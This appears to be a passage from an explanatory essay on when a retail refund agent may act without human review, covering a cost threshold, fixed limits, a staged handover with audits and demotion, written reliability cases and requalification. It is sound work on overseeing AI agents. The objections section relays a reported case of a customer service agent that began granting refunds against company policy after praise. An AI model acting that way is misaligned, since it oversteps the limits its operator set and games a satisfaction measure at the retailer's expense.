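*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent condition for software that reads documents such as invoices.

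Suppose, for illustration, that p = 1%, d = 70% and c = $1, or two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. The agent should act alone only where an error costs less than 1 / (0.01 × 0.7) ≈ $143. Suppose also that a wrong refund costs the amount paid plus $20 of staff time to correct it. An error on the $60 kettle then costs $80, so review saves an average of 56 cents, less than the $1 it costs. For a $500 refund, review saves an average of $3.64.

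The limit rises when reviewers catch fewer errors. If clerks caught only 39% of errors, the share of hidden defects that programmers caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the limit would be $256. The agent would be no safer, but each dollar spent on review would catch fewer errors. The retailer should therefore try to improve the review before dropping it.

One review can catch several kinds of error, so the retailer has to add up the savings. In the earlier example, a data leak cost $200,000 and happened once in 200,000 cases, so checking for leaks with the same 70% catch rate saves an average of 70 cents a case. Neither leaks nor wrong kettle refunds alone would justify a $1 review, but checking for both saves $1.26 a case.

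### Where the rule fails

Suppose the retailer eliminates the wrong refunds and only the leaks remain. Review now saves less than it costs, so under the rule the agent should act alone. But although losses from leaks average a dollar a case, the retailer will lose nothing for months and then $200,000, which would bankrupt it if it had only $150,000 in reserve.

The rule also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the firm includes it in L. If the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the customer loses $60 and the retailer keeps it. A retailer that calculated L from its own accounts would count wrongful refusals as savings.

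Errors can also cause further errors. If the agent marks the wrong kettle order as settled, it may read that record a month later and refuse the gift buyer's genuine claim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm per action rise with the share of unreviewed actions. In its examples, it is cheapest to let the agent handle 78% of actions autonomously when the basic expected harm is about a third of the review cost, and 8% when it is 80% of the review cost. A firm that treated each action separately would choose full autonomy in both cases. The percentages depend on how fast errors spread, which a firm would have to measure.

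Finally, the retailer can only estimate p, so it should use the upper confidence bound. Suppose it audits 500 cases and finds two errors. At the observed rate of 0.4%, the agent could act alone where an error costs up to $357. But the true rate could be as high as 1.25% at 95% confidence, which cuts the limit to $114. If the retailer instead audits 100 cases and finds no errors, the observed rate would set no limit. But by the rule of three, p could still be 3%, which lowers the limit to $48, too low even for the kettle.

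### Why some actions need a fixed limit

British safety regulators let firms weigh cost against risk reduction, but only when the risk is below a limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, requires operators to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost". Below that level, they must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and larger risks require more analysis.

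The retailer could likewise ban payments to any card that didn't pay for the order, and emails that contain another customer's address, even if such errors seem to cost little on average. An action gate can enforce some fixed limits without human approval. For example, it can compare two card numbers more reliably than a tired clerk. Where software can't recognise the danger, a person should approve the action or the agent shouldn't have permission to take it.

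Firms need to limit an agent's irreversible actions even when the average harm is modest. Handing over work gradually relies on finding and correcting mistakes, which works only if the firm can recover from them.

An overall score can't replace these limits. If correct amounts make up 10% of the score, an agent that gets every amount wrong and everything else right scores 90%, and beats one that scores 85% on everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical item and requires the upper confidence bound to stay below it. To show with 95% confidence that one error rate is below one in 1,000, the retailer needs 2,995 independent cases without a failure. To have 95% confidence in five such limits at once, it could test each at 99%, which takes 4,603 such cases.

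### A staged handover

The retailer can let the agent do more as evidence accumulates. In the table, a low-loss case is a refund of up to $80, so an error costs at most $100. The retailer has 1,600 such cases a day. The thresholds are illustrative, and the percentages in brackets are upper bounds at 95% confidence.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence to collect | Advance when | Go back when |
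|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parallel running | Proposes decisions that have no effect, while clerks settle every case | Disagreements with clerks, judged by a senior clerk | At most 16 errors in 500 cases (5%) | The agent proposes a serious breach that the gate would allow: fix it and start again |
| 2. Acting with approval | Pays once a clerk approves | Corrections, planted errors, a full audit of 2,000 low-loss cases | At most 12 errors in the audit (1%) and none serious | Any serious error, or an error rate above 5% |
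| 3. Alone on a small share | Pays without review in a random 5% of low-loss cases, or 80 a day | A later audit of all 80, complaints | At most 12 errors in 2,000 cases (1%) and none serious | Any serious error, or four errors in a day |
| 4. Alone on more | Pays without review in 25% of low-loss cases, then in all of them | A later audit of 100 random cases a day | At most 12 errors in 2,000 audited cases at the 25% step, and none serious | Any serious error, or four errors in a day's audit |

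*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, calls parallel running "shadow mode" and describes it as the most important discipline. It can reveal missing data, fragile connections between systems, and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. The clerk also decides without seeing the agent's proposal. But the agent can't ask the customer for a photograph, because the customer is dealing with the clerk. Comparing their decisions also won't reveal a mistake that both make.

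For the second stage, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also recommends planting errors, because a low correction rate may only mean that clerks have stopped checking. In its scheme, an agent advances on a skill only if its correction rate is low and below the rate three periods earlier, and a person authorises the change. Demotion is automatic. Taken literally, this test would hold back an agent that made one error in 1,000 cases every month, because it wasn't improving. A fixed threshold avoids this. The company that proposed the scheme tried parts of it on 40 to 60 prompts per test. These tests measured output quality but not whether the promotion rule prevents failures.

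The third stage limits the damage from faults that appear only in live use. If every unreviewed decision on one day were wrong, the loss would be at most $8,000. Choosing the 5% at random also gives the retailer a fair comparison with the cases that clerks still approve. If errors rise in both groups before Christmas, the season is probably the cause. The retailer should record wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that when logs omit the type of failure, even assessors who try to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

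Many published thresholds rest on small samples. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), which concerns agents that release software, grants the most autonomy after 100 deployments with 95% success and no policy violations. An agent that breaks a policy once in every 100 deployments on average has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation.

Taking a task back from an agent should be easier than handing it over. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, requires at least three, five and then eight work cycles for successive promotions, with no critical errors during the evaluation. A single critical error triggers an immediate demotion, and any team member can initiate a demotion without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) adds a circuit breaker that can return every agent in a network operations system to giving advice if the overall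 failure rate jumps. The retailer could return its agent to that role only if it kept enough clerks to take over. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests reserving some decisions for people, partly to preserve their skills. The retailer could also compare those independent decisions with the agent's.

### Does staging reduce failures?

There seems to be no study that compares failure rates for agents with and without a staged handover, but the theoretical case for one is reasonable. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes expanding the use of a new system in steps, so that the risk stays acceptable while safe operation builds confidence for the next step. The steps can't be too large. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone who knows only that a system has handled 2,000 cases without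 a serious error should put the chance of another 2,000 without one at 50%, and the chance of another 20,000 at only 9%.

The practical evidence comes from ordinary software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases changes to a few machines or a small region first, compares them with unchanged machines, and usually reverses the change automatically if a check fails. The paper reports that this prevents "a significant number" of incidents a year, but gives no count and no comparison with releases that skipped the checks. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that tests on small releases at Netflix caught bugs and slowdowns before they reached the main service.

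Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a trigger. At Meta, engineers stopped investigating checks that often raised them. A year of work cut the false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, and the company lets engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data before they use it. The retailer could test its four-error trigger the same way.

These results may not carry over to agents, because the measurements that detect a crash don't detect a wrong refund. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that researchers have given little formal attention to staged releases of models whose inputs are changing. Pan and colleagues describe some of the main controls for agents as sound engineering practice, but say nobody has yet quantified their effect on reliability in service. The best reason to stage a handover is probably that it limits how much can go wrong before the firm notices,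 and this holds even if nobody has measured a reduction in failures.

### The written reliability case

A reliability case is a short document that states what a firm claims about an agent, when the claim holds and why anyone should believe it. Pan and colleagues advise writing it before giving the agent more autonomy. They also advise keeping irreversible actions gated until the controls have worked in service. A case for the refund agent at the end of stage 3 might look like this, with invented results:

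| Heading | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent gets fewer than 1% of cases wrong, at 95% confidence |
| Envelope | English-language damage claims of up to $80, no duplicate orders on the account, current model, prompt, tools, refund policy and action gate |
| Definition of failure | Wrong amount, wrong recipient, wrongful refusal, skipped identity check or disclosure of personal data |
| Evidence | 11 errors in 2,000 audited cases, none serious (upper bound 0.91%), and the gate stopped all 3,000 forged payments |
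| Monitoring | Audit of 100 random cases a day, with planted errors to test the auditors |
| Limits | No evidence about attacks, and none that serious errors are rarer than about one in 670 cases |
| Owner and expiry | Head of customer service, 90 days or the next change to the configuration |

The envelope excludes the customer with two kettle orders, so software has to detect duplicates and send those cases to a clerk. If nobody builds that check, the agent will handle cases for which the retailer has no evidence. The entry on limits is easy to omit, but a manager can learn from it why the same document can't justify letting the agent pay $500 refunds alone.

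### Which changes require requalification

A new model can change how the agent behaves in every case, so the retailer should repeat all the stages. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends retesting at regular intervals, because newer models are not always more reliable. An expiry date also helps if the supplier changes the model without telling the retailer.

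If the retailer changes the agent's prompt or refund policy, it could replay past cases for which it knows the right decision, then return to stage 3. If it adds a tool, it needs to test the cases that use that tool. If it only tightens the action gate, it can test the gate and watch how the agent responds to blocked payments.

The evidence can also become outdated when the customers change, for example before Christmas or when the retailer enters a new country. Firms tend to reuse all of their old evidence or none of it, according to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026). The paper calculates how much of the old evidence still counts when a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer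 is no more dangerous. The paper leaves software changes for future work, so the retailer can't use this calculation for a new model.

### Objections to the staged approach

Staged tests miss rare failures. If a serious error happens once in 100,000 cases, a test of 2,000 cases has about a 2% chance of including one. An agent could pass every stage and still leak a customer's address the following month. With driverless cars, the public also bears the risk while the developer gathers evidence, and each software update can introduce new faults. The retailer's fixed limits therefore have to stay in place at every stage, including the last.

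People and agents can also game the measures. Amla (2026), in *preventing agentic ai drift*, gives a second-hand account of a customer service agent that began granting refunds more freely after it approved one against company policy and received a glowing public review. If the retailer had advanced its agent on customer satisfaction, it would have mistaken this behaviour for success. Staff can game even a sound audit by repeating it until the agent passes. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 4% chance of passing the 2,000-case audit, but an 18% chance of passing at least one of five. The retailer should set the thresholds beforehand, count failed attempts, and have someone outside the project choose and judge the cases.

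A firm may update its agent faster than it can requalify it. At ten minutes a case, auditing 2,000 cases takes 333 hours and costs $10,000. With an error rate of 1%, letting the agent act alone on all 1,600 low-loss cases saves $1,600 a day in review. It also lets through about 11 more errors a day at $80 each, which reduces the net saving to about $700 a day. Each version of the agent has to stay in use for about two weeks to recover the cost of its audit. A retailer that edits the prompt every Monday would lose money if it fully requalified the agent each time. It could save its edits for a quarterly release, or replay past cases automatically between full audits. Replays are much cheaper, but the new version may ask a question that the customer in the saved case never answered. Staff will also learn less from each replay if they adjust the prompt until the agent passes the same saved cases.

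Delay also has drawbacks, especially where the human process is worse. While a safer driverless taxi waits for approval, people ride with more dangerous drivers. For the refund agent, the cost of waiting depends heavily on the stage. Suppose clerks working alone spend ten minutes, or $5, on each case and get 2% wrong. If they review the agent's proposals instead, the retailer saves about $8,000 a day in labour and the error rate falls to 0.3%. The 34 fewer errors a day save another $2,700. Each extra day of parallel running costs nearly $11,000, while each extra day of approval costs only about $700. The retailer should keep parallel running short, perhaps a week to cover weekday and weekend customers, but can take longer to remove the clerk.
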